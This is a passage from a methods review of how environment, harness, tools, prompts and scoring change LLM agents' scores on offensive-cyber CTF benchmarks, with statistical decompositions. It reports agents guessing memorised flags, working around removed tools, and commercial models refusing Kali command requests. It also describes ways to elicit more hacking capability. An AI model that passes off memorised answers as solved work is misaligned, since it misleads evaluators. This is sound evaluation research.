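Crossed designs exist outside cybersecurity. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes *Corral*, a framework that varies the model and the scaffold independently on a fixed set of tasks to measure the contribution of each. Public leaderboards are often far from fully crossed. In the data that Hardy and colleagues took from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the programming benchmark USACO has 13 models and two scaffolds but only 14 combinations of the two. Only one model therefore ran with both scaffolds, and the comparison between scaffolds depends heavily on it. The web-browsing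 benchmark Online-Mind2Web also has 13 models and two scaffolds, but with 23 combinations, so ten models ran with both. Shared models can also link results across separate leaderboards, as *Agent psychometrics* does, but the links depend on the assumption that a model's ability carries over unchanged.

### When the condition reverses a ranking

A shared shift moves every model by the same amount and so preserves their order, but the model-by-condition term η can reverse it. Suppose that, on the same three tasks as before, model A has θ = 0.4 and model B has θ = 0 in a first harness. A second harness has a shared shift of 0.5, with η = −0.5 for A and η = 0.5 for B. A stays at 0.4 because the two effects cancel, while B rises to 1, above A.

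| | First harness | Second harness | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| Model B | 50% | 70% | 60% |

Model A is more capable if the first harness is the standard condition. Model B is more capable if the models are compared by their best elicited performance, 70% against 59%. B is also slightly ahead on average when the two harnesses count equally, but A would lead if the second harness had less than about 42% of the weight. The rankings disagree even though the arithmetic is correct and the measurements are not noisy, and adding more tasks like these three would not make them agree.

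Hardy and colleagues put this last point into a formula for reliability, which here means the share of the variation in models' average scores that reflects lasting differences between them. As the number of tasks grows without limit, reliability approaches

$$\frac{\sigma^2_\theta}{\sigma^2_\theta+\sigma^2_\eta/n_c}$$

where the σ² terms are the variances of θ and η across models, and *n* with subscript *c* is the number of harnesses. If η varies half as much as θ, measured by variance, a single harness limits reliability to 0.67 however many tasks it runs. Two harnesses raise the limit to 0.80 and four raise it to 0.89.

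Across 22 general agent benchmarks, estimated reliabilities were 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking models alone. Adding an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the reliabilities for models by no more than about 0.10. A laboratory that wants to rank models and has money for more runs may therefore get more reliable rankings by repeating its existing tasks in a second scaffold than by writing new tasks for the first.

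## Experiments that change the operating environment and the tools

*Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks* (Merves, Conaway and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the operating environment affects agents' performance by giving them challenges from NYU CTF Bench on two different machines. One ran Ubuntu, as in the original benchmark, and the other ran a customised Kali Linux with more than 100 penetration-testing tools preinstalled. The solve rate was 9.5 percentage points higher on Kali, which would be 19 more flags over the benchmark's 200 tasks.

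Merves and colleagues also ranked ten models from seven providers on all 200 challenges. Claude 4.5 Opus came first with 59% and Gemini 3 Pro second with 52%, a smaller gap than the one between the Kali and Ubuntu machines. A company that compared its own model's Kali score with a competitor's Ubuntu score could therefore rank the two models wrongly, even if both companies had run their tests properly.

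### What an average gain can hide

An average gain of 9.5 points could come about in several ways. Kali might make every task slightly easier for every model (a shared shift). It might turn 19 tasks from hopeless to easy and leave the other 181 unchanged (an item-by-condition effect). Or half the models might gain 19 points and the rest nothing (a model-by-condition effect). Some item-by-condition effect is almost certain, because a password cracker doesn't help with a puzzle that needs only algebra, but measuring it requires comparing results task by task.

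The gain was also measured with a particular harness. Merves and colleagues started from D-CIPHER, in which one agent plans and others carry out the plan, and added agents that look for suitable tools during a task. A large toolkit probably helps an agent more when other agents find tools for it than when it has to find them itself.

Two prompting methods meant to help the agents often lowered their performance in well-equipped environments. In auto-prompting, a separate agent explores the challenge first and writes the opening prompt for the others. Category tips give advice for a type of task, such as cryptography. The effect of a prompt therefore depends on the environment, so an evaluator can't measure the effects of the two separately and add them up. A laboratory that tuned its prompts in a sparse environment would have to test them again in a better-equipped one.

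Comparisons with older results cannot replace an experiment of this kind. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) gives 19.0% as D-CIPHER's earlier score on NYU CTF Bench. The later score of 59% reflects newer models, a new environment and changes to the harness, so the increase cannot be used to estimate how much Kali contributed.

### Freedom to install tools

A much smaller experiment shows that the average can be misleading. *Measuring LLM Tool-Use Efficiency in Cryptographic Capture-the-Flag Competitions* (Iordache, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested three models on 15 cryptography challenges under three sets of rules. Under the first, the agent could only read the files and reason. Under the second, it could also run Python with the standard library. Under the third, it could install any library or program from the internet. Each model had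 three attempts per challenge under each set of rules, or 45 runs per set.

| Model | Reasoning only | Python standard library | Free to install anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 3 | 18 | 11 |
| Grok 4.1 | 2 | 18 | 18 |
| Grok 4.1 with reasoning | 2 | 22 | 24 |
| All runs | 7 of 135 | 58 of 135 | 53 of 135 |

Being able to run code made a very large difference to all three models. Being able to install software seems to have made almost no difference on average, but that average combines large effects in both directions. On the BabyRSA-2019 challenge, successes rose from one in nine to eight in nine because the agents installed a library with a ready-made function for finding the next prime number. On the other 14 challenges together, successes fell from 57 to 45 out of 126. This is an item-by-condition effect, and the increase on BabyRSA-2019 would be hard to attribute to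 chance.

The evidence on the models is weaker. Haiku lost seven solves and the reasoning version of Grok gained two. Iordache infers that extra tools hinder models below some threshold of reasoning ability, but a difference of that size between sets of 45 runs could easily be chance. Each run also had a limit of 300 seconds, so an agent that spent a minute installing software had less time for the puzzle. A longer limit might have reduced the loss in solves.

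### Withdrawing a tool but leaving the program installed

Government institutes ran a broader set of comparisons in a joint exercise on how to test agents, described in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). In the cyber part, the UK's AISI, the European Union's AI Office and Australia tested two open models, called Model E and Model F, on the 40 tasks in Cybench and 79 from InterCode-CTF. In the standard condition, each model had ten attempts at every task, up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and separate tools for running Bash commands and Python scripts. The institutes then changed one setting at a time.

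One variation removed either the Bash tools or the Python tool. Bash and Python stayed installed on the machine, and the prompt still listed the missing tool as available. Both models worked around this by starting Python from Bash when the Python tool was missing and running shell commands from Python scripts when the Bash tools were missing. Success rates fell somewhat. Model E did worse without the Bash tools than without the Python tool, while Model F did about equally well in both cases.

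That pattern looks like a model-by-condition effect, but the exercise can't confirm it. Seah and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and benchmarks, and found no significant effect from removing a tool. The best-fitting version had one term for tool access, common to both AI models, so it estimated the effect they shared, not any difference between them. Ten attempts per task were also far too few to detect moderate effects on single tasks.

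The workarounds also used many tokens. On InterCode-CTF, removing the Python tool added 604 million tokens to Model E's total and 372 million to Model F's, or roughly 760,000 and 470,000 for each of the 790 attempts. The limit of 2.5 million tokens left room for this. Under a tighter limit, like Cybench's original 15 steps, an agent that used several steps to discover that a tool was missing would probably have failed more tasks. The small drop in success therefore applies to a generous limit and an intervention that was easy to undo. Seah and colleagues suggest removing Python altogether next time.

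### Temperature, prompts and repeated attempts

Temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, produced the exercise's clearest difference between models. The institutes tried values from 0.55 to 1.15, and Model E's success rate declined significantly at the higher values while Model F's did not. (Seah and colleagues swap the two names in their closing list of findings, but the decline is Model E's in both their fitted model and their detailed results.) On InterCode-CTF, Model E made 142% more distinct tool calls at 1.15 than at 0.55, and its average score was 39% lower.

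This is a model-by-condition effect, and it may well be large enough to change the ranking. At a temperature of 1.0, Model E solved 67.5% of InterCode-CTF and Model F solved 56.5%. If Model E also scored about 67% at the lowest temperature, a relative fall of 39% would have taken it to about 41%, well behind Model F.

But settings other than temperature also differed between the two models. Model F could choose only from the 64 most likely next tokens, and only from those that together made up 95% of the probability. Model E had no such limits, so at a high temperature it sometimes picked very unlikely tokens. Seah and colleagues think this explains the difference in sensitivity. If so, the sensitivity may come from each model's default settings. Giving both models the same limits would test this.

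Changes to the prompt had smaller effects. One variant asked the models to set out their reasoning, and another asked them to reason step by step and included a worked example.

| Average success on InterCode-CTF | Standard prompt | Reasoning prompt | Step-by-step prompt with example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 67.5% | 62.0% | 62.8% |
| Model F | 56.5% | 55.6% | 50.8% |

All four scores fell, and scores on Cybench also fell slightly. The fitted model showed no significant effect of the prompt, but it pooled the two benchmarks. Model F's score varied by about 5.5 points between attempts, and each average covers ten attempts, so its drop of 5.7 points with the worked example is slightly larger than expected from rerunning the same tasks. A small shared decline is therefore plausible. The reasoning prompt appears to have lowered Model E's score more than Model F's, but the 4.6-point difference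 could be due to chance.

The number of attempts matters mainly because of how the attempts are scored. Model F solved 45 of the 79 InterCode-CTF tasks on some attempts but not others, and Model E did the same on 39. Scoring each task by the best of ten attempts instead of the average therefore favours a model whose successes are spread over many tasks. The uncertainty in the success rates shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so five more attempts added little precision.

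### Faults that affect particular tasks

The exercise's most direct evidence of item-by-condition effects was unplanned. Task 7 of InterCode-CTF requires a file from the internet. Both models failed it on all ten attempts, and in a transcript that Seah and colleagues examined, the machine could not look up the website's address. The file opened normally in a browser. In task 79, the prompt gave the name of a file as encrypt.txt instead of encrypt.py, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Stronger models might have got past both problems, but a low score on these two tasks is poor evidence of weak hacking skills.

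It is harder to say how common such faults were. A search of the transcripts found phrases such as "Service unavailable" in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. Both models worked on the same kind of machine, so the difference must come from what they tried to do or from how the search picked up their output. A second search, by a language model, found failed internet access in almost all of about 40 hard tasks and in very few easy ones. Missing programs showed a similar pattern.

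The lack of internet access and software may have made those tasks hard. Or the tasks may have been hard anyway, and agents that got stuck began looking for help online and trying every program they could think of. In the standard condition, failed runs averaged 133 messages and successful runs 28, so failed runs had many more chances for something to go wrong. The old transcripts aren't enough to separate the two explanations, but running the same tasks again on a machine with internet access would be.

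### Knowing the commands

A full toolkit helps only an agent that knows how to use it. *KaliBench* (Li, Suryanto and colleagues, 2026) tested this knowledge in isolation by having models turn 5,000 plain-English requests into commands for 1,642 Kali tools. There was no target to attack, and the model had one attempt at each command. In the hardest mode, it received only the request. The second mode added the names of 20 tools, one of them correct, and the third also added those tools' official documentation.

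Across 24 configurations of open models, the average share of exactly correct commands was 22% with no help, 28% with the list of names and 73% with the documentation. Even without help, the models chose the right tool 72% of the time. They mostly went wrong on the options that follow a tool's name, where one wrong letter can make the command useless. If the same holds for agents in a CTF container, agents given 100 tools without manuals would still get many commands wrong, although they can usually ask a program for its help text and try again.

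The documentation improved every model's score, so there was a large shared shift. It also changed the order of the models.

| Exactly correct commands | Request only | With tool names | With documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 41.3% | 52.0% | 74.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.0% | 40.2% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters, with reasoning | 20.9% | 27.7% | 80.9% |
| RedSage-Ins, 8 billion parameters, trained for security | 19.7% | 26.1% | 67.2% |

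GLM-5.2 scored highest of the open models without documentation, but with documentation it fell behind a version of Qwen3 that had scored half as much in the hardest mode. With 5,000 requests in each mode, chance can't explain a reversal of that size. The percentage scale can't explain it either, because converting the scores to logits would leave them in the same order. This is the strongest evidence here of a model-by-condition effect. It suggests that recalling commands from memory and working from a manual are partly separate abilities. If so, a machine or harness that gives the agent manuals would favour different models from one that doesn't.

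Item-by-condition effects seem to have been smaller, at least across broad categories. Li and colleagues sorted the tools into 23 areas and found that mostly the same areas were hard in all three modes. Hardware tools were an exception and remained relatively difficult even with the documentation. Their documentation may be unusually long or complicated.

Refusals make the scores of commercial models harder to interpret. Without any help, Claude Opus 5 got 59.9% of the commands right among the requests it answered, and OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.5, got 55.8%. But Claude answered only 3,675 of the 5,000 requests, while Codex answered 4,633. When Li and colleagues counted missing answers as wrong, Codex led by 51.7% to 44.0%. They attribute the missing answers to the companies' safety restrictions. Counting refusals as failures makes sense when measuring what the public version of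 a model will do for an attacker, but not when measuring what the model knows. The percentages for answered requests aren't a clean measure of knowledge either, because the two systems answered different sets of requests.

### Tools with and without a clue

Success attributed to tools may also come from information supplied with the task. Ibrahim and Salama (2026), in *ACTS A multi-tier benchmark evaluating LLM cipher identification under controlled blind conditions*, asked models to identify which of seven methods had encrypted each of 127 files. Identifying ciphers is only a small part of security work, but the design is useful because it varies both the tools and whether models see the original filename. That filename, such as AES-256-CBC_1kb.bin, contains the answer.

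| Correct identifications | Filename hidden | Filename shown |
|---|---|---|
| Three models without tools, average | 30.8% | 71.7% |
| One agent with Kali tools | 41.3% | 92.9% |

With Kali tools, the agent scored 92.9% when it could see the filename but 41.3% when the filename was removed. Guessing would give about 14%. An evaluator who saw only the higher score might mistake it for skill at analysing encrypted data, but a simple text search of the filenames gets every answer right. Showing the filename therefore replaces a test of analysis with a test of reading, which is a configural failure of invariance.

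Scores in the row with tools are about 10 points higher without the filename and 21 points higher with it, but these gaps can't be attributed to the tools alone because the rows also differ in model and harness. The agent with tools ran on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while the three models without tools were Gemma 4, GPT-OSS and Nemotron Super. Because the bottom row contains only one agent, we also can't tell whether the filename would help other agents with tools equally.

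The results without tools do show a model-by-condition effect. With the names hidden, GPT-OSS scored 30.7% and the smaller Gemma 4 scored 24.4%. With the names shown, they scored 80.3% and 45.7%. Showing the names made the gap between the models much wider than their ability to analyse the files would suggest.

### Whether tool skill belongs to the construct

Some evaluators would reply that choosing and installing tools is part of hacking, so a test should not do it for the agent. This is a reasonable view, since human competitors prepare their own machines and a penetration tester who couldn't install a network scanner would be of little use to a client. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark set in simulated networks, starts agents on an Ubuntu machine with common tools such as the network scanner nmap and lets them install others when a task calls for them. An agent that needs another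 program there but doesn't try to install it has shown a real weakness.

A failure caused by a missing tool counts as lack of skill only if the agent could have got the tool. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* reports that many failures in the InterCode-CTF logs began with a missing Python library, which the agent tried to install but couldn't because of system errors. A skilled user can repair some broken installations, but nobody can download a library onto a machine without internet access. An agent may also be unable to use a program that is already installed. Debuggers require continuing interaction with the user, and *EnIGMA*, a CTF agent, had to include special tools before a model could operate one. A reasonable check is to give a competent person the same machine, permissions and time limit. If that person can't get the tool working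 either, the failure is due to the test rather than the agent's lack of skill.

How much tool skill should count also depends on how the score will be used. Since Kali is free, the well-stocked machine is the right one for estimating what an attacker could achieve from their own computer. But an agent that has just broken into an office computer has to start with whatever tools are on it, and finding or building others is a large part of the job. A sparse machine is a fairer test of that situation.

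Evaluators can run each model on both a stocked machine and a sparse one with internet access, and publish both scores, without first deciding whether tool skill is part of the construct. The difference between the scores then measures how well each model equips itself, provided that the time limit leaves room for installing tools. But even if tool skill is part of the construct, comparing one model's score on Kali with another's on Ubuntu isn't justified, because the first model starts with part of the test already done.

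## Experiments that change the agent harness

Changing the harness alters what the model sees of the machine and how it can respond, even if the machine stays the same. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested the effect on Cybench by running two models in four versions of their agent. In the standard version, structured bash, the model writes a reflection, a plan, a thought and a log along with each command. In the action-only version, it writes only the command. A third version gives the model a pseudoterminal, an emulated terminal that keeps its state from one command to the next, and a fourth adds web search. Each model had three attempts at each of the 40 tasks, and a task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

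| Tasks solved | Structured bash | Action only | Pseudoterminal | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 5 | 4 | 6 |

Claude and GPT-4o solve the same number of tasks with structured bash, but Claude solves twice as many with the pseudoterminal. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the effect of the harness depends on the model. They suggest that a pseudoterminal or web search gives a model more possible actions but also adds complexity, which can hurt its performance.

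The harness change may have affected the two models differently, which would be a model-by-condition effect, but the evidence is thin. Claude solved one more task with the pseudoterminal than with structured bash, while GPT-4o solved three fewer. The pattern was the same when the agents had subtasks to guide them, with Claude going from seven tasks to 11 and GPT-4o from nine to eight. Nobody repeated the whole comparison, so we don't know how much these numbers would change in a second run with the same harnesses.

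### From 40% to 95% on InterCode-CTF

In 2023, GPT-4 scored 40% on InterCode-CTF in the original harness. Google DeepMind later reported 29% for Gemini 1.0, and EnIGMA reached 72%. In December 2024, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, a paper by Palisade Research, reported 95% and argued that earlier studies had failed to bring out what the models could already do.

Some of the rise came from Palisade removing 15 of the 100 tasks, 12 of them because they needed unavailable internet resources. GPT-4 solved 40 of the other 85 (47%) in a harness close to the original. Allowing ten attempts instead of one raised this to 53 (62%).

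Palisade then made many other changes. Its final agent used ReAct, a method in which the model writes a thought before each action. *InterCode* had already compared ReAct with simple retrying and found more error correction with ReAct. Palisade's agent also made a plan partway through, had 30 turns instead of ten, received more of each command's output and worked on Kali Linux with extra tools. "Structured output", an OpenAI feature, kept its replies in a fixed format. GPT-4o wrote the thoughts and commands, and o1-preview wrote the plan.

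| Harness and model | Attempts | Solved, of 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, GPT-4 | 1 | 40 |
| Original, GPT-4o | 1 | 26 |
| Original, o1-preview | 1 | 49 |
| Original, GPT-4o | 10 | 43 |
| Final, GPT-4o throughout | 5 | 79 |
| Final, GPT-4o with plans by o1-preview | 5 | 81 |
| Final, GPT-4o-mini with plans by o1-preview | 5 | 71 |

Newer models explain little of the rise. GPT-4o came out after GPT-4 but did worse in the original harness. With GPT-4o as the only model, the new harness, tools and turn limit raised the total from 43 tasks to 79, even though the agent had half as many attempts. Using o1-preview for the plans added two more tasks.

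The choice of model still mattered within each harness. In the original harness, o1-preview solved 23 more tasks than GPT-4o on a single attempt, and in the final one, the smaller GPT-4o-mini solved ten fewer than GPT-4o. Palisade doesn't report a result for GPT-4 in the final agent, so we can't tell exactly how much of the rise from 40 to 81 came from the model and how much from the harness.

GPT-4o may have done badly at first partly because of formatting. When Palisade went back to InterCode's way of reading commands, without structured output, the final agent solved eight fewer tasks. Undoing any of the other changes to the harness, tools or limits reduced its total by only three or four. An evaluator who saw only GPT-4o's 26 solves might have attributed the poor result to its hacking skills alone.

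The 95% is probably somewhat too high as a forecast for new tasks of the same kind. Palisade improved the agent over several weeks on the same tasks it used for scoring, and preinstalled programs that the model had tried to use on those tasks. Remembering material from training may also have helped the model. An early agent running GPT-3.5 sometimes guessed flags that belonged to other tasks, and an agent that Palisade told to submit flags without solving anything got nine right, although seven of those tasks were very easy. But memory can't easily explain the rise with GPT-4o, because the model would have remembered the same material in both harnesses.

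### Five harnesses with one model

Published comparisons of security agents often don't establish why one agent outscores another. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* attributes D-CIPHER's lead of 5.5 percentage points over EnIGMA on NYU CTF Bench to its division of work among three agents. But the two scores come from separate papers, so the systems may have run with different models, budgets or environments.

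*Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues, 2026) tested a single model, Alias Robotics' mid-range alias2-mini, in five harnesses on 33 Cybench tasks, with one run per task and the same time limits. The model solved 15 tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code and 15 in OpenAI's Codex. It solved 10 in the coding agent Mistral Vibe, 10 in a small harness called GCAI, and 7 in a harness called CAI.

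The results span 24 percentage points with a single model. CAI was at a disadvantage because it stopped at its own limits of $10 and 100 turns. Alias Robotics developed both CAI and GCAI, but neither came first, so favouritism can't explain the results. GCAI even had an advantage, because an automated process had repeatedly rewritten its code and kept the versions that did better on Cybench tasks.

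Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that the best harness is a combination, because different harnesses solve different tasks. Their results support this only weakly. Excluding Mistral Vibe, which they tested separately, the harnesses solved 17 tasks between them. Claude Code and Codex each solved 15, and 14 of those were the same tasks. These 14 included all ten that GCAI solved and six of the seven that CAI solved. We would see roughly this pattern if some harnesses were simply better than others and all of them found the same tasks hard.

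The four harnesses solved 17 tasks between them. Only one harness solved each of three of these tasks, and chance could explain those three results. When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran the same harnesses again, side by side, all four failed a task that only Codex had solved before, and at least one solved a task that all four had previously failed. In a separate test, alias2-mini solved 16 tasks when given three attempts at each, so using four harnesses achieved little more than allowing extra attempts.

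A final version let the agents share notes and solved 19 tasks. But CAI made three of the new solves without reading or writing any notes, so sharing can't have caused those.

### Plain coding agents against purpose-built systems

Many research groups have built elaborate harnesses for penetration testing. MAPTA has separate agents for coordinating, attacking and checking the results, and PentestGPT V2 adds 38 tools, a memory and a search over possible attack paths. *Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) examines how much these additions improve on what the same model can do in an ordinary coding agent.

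One experiment used the XBOW benchmark, which has 104 vulnerable web applications, and placed a new random flag in each application before every run. Three general-purpose coding agents (Codex, OpenCode and Pi) attempted the whole benchmark twice. All three used GPT-5 and ran on Kali Linux, with a limit of $0.75 per task.

| Agent with GPT-5 | First pass | Second pass | Solved at least once | Solved both times |
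|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 70 | 70 | 81 | 59 |
| OpenCode | 57 | 54 | 67 | 44 |
| Pi | 58 | 46 | 65 | 39 |

Codex scored 70 on both passes, but its outcome changed on 22 tasks. Switching from Codex to OpenCode changed the outcome on only slightly more tasks, 25, judging by the significance test that Dhakal and colleagues report for the first pass. But Codex was the agent that succeeded on 19 of those 25, whereas the changes between its own two passes cancelled out. Counting changed outcomes without checking their direction can therefore hide a real harness effect.

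Codex may have led partly because OpenAI also made the model. It cost about 2.3 times as much per pass as the other two agents, which tended to stop earlier on tasks they failed. With security advice added to its prompt, Codex averaged 61 solves with one version and 64 with another, compared with 70 without the advice. Merves and colleagues similarly found that extra prompting often hurt agents in well-equipped environments.

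The purpose-built systems did better than plain Codex with the same models. With GPT-5, MAPTA had a published score of 76.9%, while Codex averaged 67.3%. With GPT-5.2, PentestGPT V2 scored 85.0%, while Codex scored 79.8%.

The 22 changed outcomes help show whether these gaps could be due to chance. A task with a chance *p* of success adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance of the total, and its outcome differs between two runs with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The variance of one run's total is therefore half the expected number of changed outcomes. For Codex with GPT-5, the variance is about 11 and the standard deviation is 3.3 tasks. If MAPTA's score varies as much, its lead of ten tasks is about 2.5 standard deviations. PentestGPT V2's lead of about five tasks is 1.5 standard deviations, so chance could easily explain it.

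Even MAPTA's lead may not come from its design. Dhakal and colleagues took both rival scores from earlier papers and had to repair about 40 of the 104 targets before running their own agents. Crediting the lead to MAPTA's harness would require running it on the repaired targets with the same budget.

Newer models made a larger difference than either purpose-built harness. In plain Codex, the average rose from 67.3% with GPT-5 to 79.8% with GPT-5.2 and 92.3% with GPT-5.5. The spending limit rose too, but GPT-5.5 solved 86% of the tasks for $0.75 or less each. The 25-point range across the three models was wider than the 17-point range across the three plain harnesses running a single model.

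### Dividing the variance

These two security studies cannot show how far the effect of a harness depends on the model, because neither ran several models in several harnesses. That takes a full grid, with repeated runs in every cell. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, built such a grid for medical tasks, not security ones, and split each score into parts. In the notation introduced earlier, but now with whole scores in percentage points, the equation is

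$$y_{mhr}=\mu+\theta_m+\gamma_h+\eta_{mh}+\varepsilon_{mhr}$$

Here μ is the average of all scores, θ and γ are now deviations from it, and ε is the deviation of run *r* from the average of its cell. Suppose that two models each run twice in two harnesses:

| | First harness | Second harness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 58, 62 | 62, 66 | 62 |
| Model B | 38, 42 | 54, 58 | 48 |
| Average | 50 | 60 | 55 |

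Model A averages 7 points above the overall average of 55, and the other model averages 7 points below it. The first harness averages 5 points below the overall average, and the second averages 5 points above it. Without an interaction, model A would average 55 + 7 − 5 = 57 in the first harness. It averages 60, so the interaction in that cell is 3 points, and it is also 3 points, up or down, in the other cells. Each run is 2 points from the average of its cell. Squaring these deviations and summing them over the eight runs gives the shares of the variance.

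| Source | Sum of squares | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 8 × 7² = 392 | 56% |
| Harness | 8 × 5² = 200 | 29% |
| Interaction | 8 × 3² = 72 | 10% |
| Rerun noise | 8 × 2² = 32 | 5% |

By the same arithmetic, the model accounts for 44% of the variation in Cybench's eight results from 2024, and the harness accounts for 24%. The other 32% is a mix of interaction and noise, which we can't separate because each pairing of model and harness has only one result.

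Wang and colleagues ran five open models in five harnesses on 107 tasks, three times each. On average, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the harness for 12%, the interaction between them for 12% and rerun noise for 18%. In the two of four task groups where they examined why the harnesses differed, the main reason was how often an agent gave any answer. On questions that an agent had answered in every harness, its scores were usually very close. A similar effect on a CTF benchmark would lower an agent's score, but the lower score would be weak evidence of how well the agent can find weaknesses.

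These percentages apply only to the models and harnesses compared. In the example above, replacing model B with one as strong as A would shrink the model's share towards zero without any change to the harnesses. Wang and colleagues found that, on tasks that required searching long patient histories, the variance between harnesses was 0.64 times the variance between models across all five models, but 1.45 times that variance across only three of them.

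### Why studies disagree about the harness

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that the harness often matters more than the model when models are about equally strong and tasks take many steps. They tested three models in three harnesses on 100 coding tasks, running each combination twice. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points. The variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models.

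Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, found nearly the reverse. They tested eight models on 54 benchmarks, including CyberGym, though most were unrelated to security. Each model ran in a common harness, Terminus-2, and in its own company's harness. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harnesses.

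Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models, mainly on coding tasks, in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness with a single command-line tool. On 45 hard tasks, rerunning a model in the same harness changed 13% of outcomes. Switching harnesses also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%. Averaged over the seven models, no harness was clearly better than another.

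*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), another coding study, found that changing the harness had little effect. Its percentages are low because they are shares of the variance in single pass-or-fail outcomes, most of which comes from neither the model nor the harness.

| Study | Tasks | Models | Harnesses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | 100 coding tasks | Three of similar strength | Three, from bare to elaborate | Harness variance 7.8 times model variance |
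| Shi and colleagues | 54 benchmarks, few on security | Eight, from weak to strong | Terminus-2 and three company harnesses | Model range 5.2 times harness range |
| Liu and Han | Mainly coding | Seven | Three in everyday use | Harness swap changes as many outcomes as a rerun |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | 642 coding tasks | Three | Three | Model 2.7% of variance, harness 0.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | 107 medical tasks | Five | Five | Model 58% of variance, harness 12%, interaction 12% |

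The choice of models explains much of the disagreement. Zhang, Xu and colleagues picked three models because they were close together on a leaderboard, so the variance between models was small. Rerun noise may account for most of that variance. The variance averaged 2.4 squared points, and three identical models would produce about 1.2 to 2.2 if reruns changed outcomes as often as in Liu and Han's coding tests. Dividing by such a small number gives a large and unstable ratio. Shi and colleagues instead included models as weak as GPT-5 nano alongside the best of their time.

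The harnesses also differed. Zhang, Xu and colleagues' barest harness never retried a failed tool call or shortened a long history, while their most elaborate one did both and checked each step. Liu and Han used finished products that all worked reasonably well. Lacking something essential in the harness can evidently hurt a model's performance a lot, while improving a harness that already works seems to help much less. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) fits this explanation. It tried four models on 58 chains of coding requests in three harnesses other than mini-SWE-agent, and none of the three improved on it.

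The effect of a harness depends on the task, because the harness has more influence when an agent runs into a limit. Liu and Han found that OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other two harnesses with one of the Qwen models, probably because it did not prompt the model to continue when a reply hit the length limit. With a DeepSeek model, OpenCode was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hard tasks but less than two points ahead on 445 others. Cybench's standard agent keeps only the last three responses, which could create a similar problem on long tasks.

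The two security studies found larger differences between harnesses than most of those Liu and Han found. This could mean that hacking is more sensitive to the harness than coding, but each security study compared harnesses with only one model. Liu and Han also calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time. Cybench has 40 tasks, so comparing harnesses on it requires repeated runs, which reduce the noise from the runs but not the uncertainty from having so few tasks.

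### A standard harness or the best one for each model

One remedy is to test every model in the same harness, which gives the standard measure of capability described earlier. But the resulting ranking is specific to that harness. On Cybench in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o would have tied if the standard had been structured bash, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have been well ahead if it had been the pseudoterminal.

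A shared harness isn't necessarily neutral either. Liu and Han cite a study in which models lost up to 29 points when they moved from the harness they were trained on to another. A model trained on the standard harness would therefore have an advantage unrelated to hacking ability.

The standard harness must also leave the important decisions to the model. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) studied a benchmark for data collection, not security, whose harness automatically retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. When the researchers gave those decisions to the model and checked its answers against the true data, eight models scored between 0 and 0.974 out of 1. A hacking harness that chose the attack and ran the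 exploit would hide the differences between models in the same way.

The other remedy is to find the best harness for each model. On Cybench, Claude then solves eight tasks and GPT-4o seven. But these scores also depend on how much effort evaluators put into each model's harness. Liu and Han mention a harness that scored 19.1% on a coding benchmark with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a full one. If a laboratory spends months on the harness for its own model and an afternoon on a competitor's, the two scores will not be a fair comparison of the models. Evaluators should at least try the same harnesses with each model and put similar effort into adapting them.

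Testing with the best harness still gives a better estimate of what an attacker could do, but it makes scores from different years incomparable, because harnesses improve along with models. Most of the rise from 40% to 95% on InterCode-CTF came from better harnesses rather than better models. Evaluators can separate the two effects by rerunning the old model whenever they adopt a new harness.

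## Experiments that change the task or the scoring

Researchers can also keep the model, machine and harness fixed and change the task. If a rewritten task requires the same exploit as the original but the solve rate changes by more than chance would explain, the score depends on something besides skill at that exploit. This inference holds only if the rewrite doesn't change the skill being tested, which is sometimes hard to judge.

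Changing the scoring rule can give an even cleaner comparison. If evaluators apply two rules to the same saved answers, the entire difference in scores comes from the rules.

### Rewriting a task's code

*Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Gorzynski and colleagues, 2026) describes Evolve-CTF, a tool that turns a CTF task written in Python into a family of 24 equivalent versions. The tool runs a reference solution on the new versions to confirm they are still solvable.

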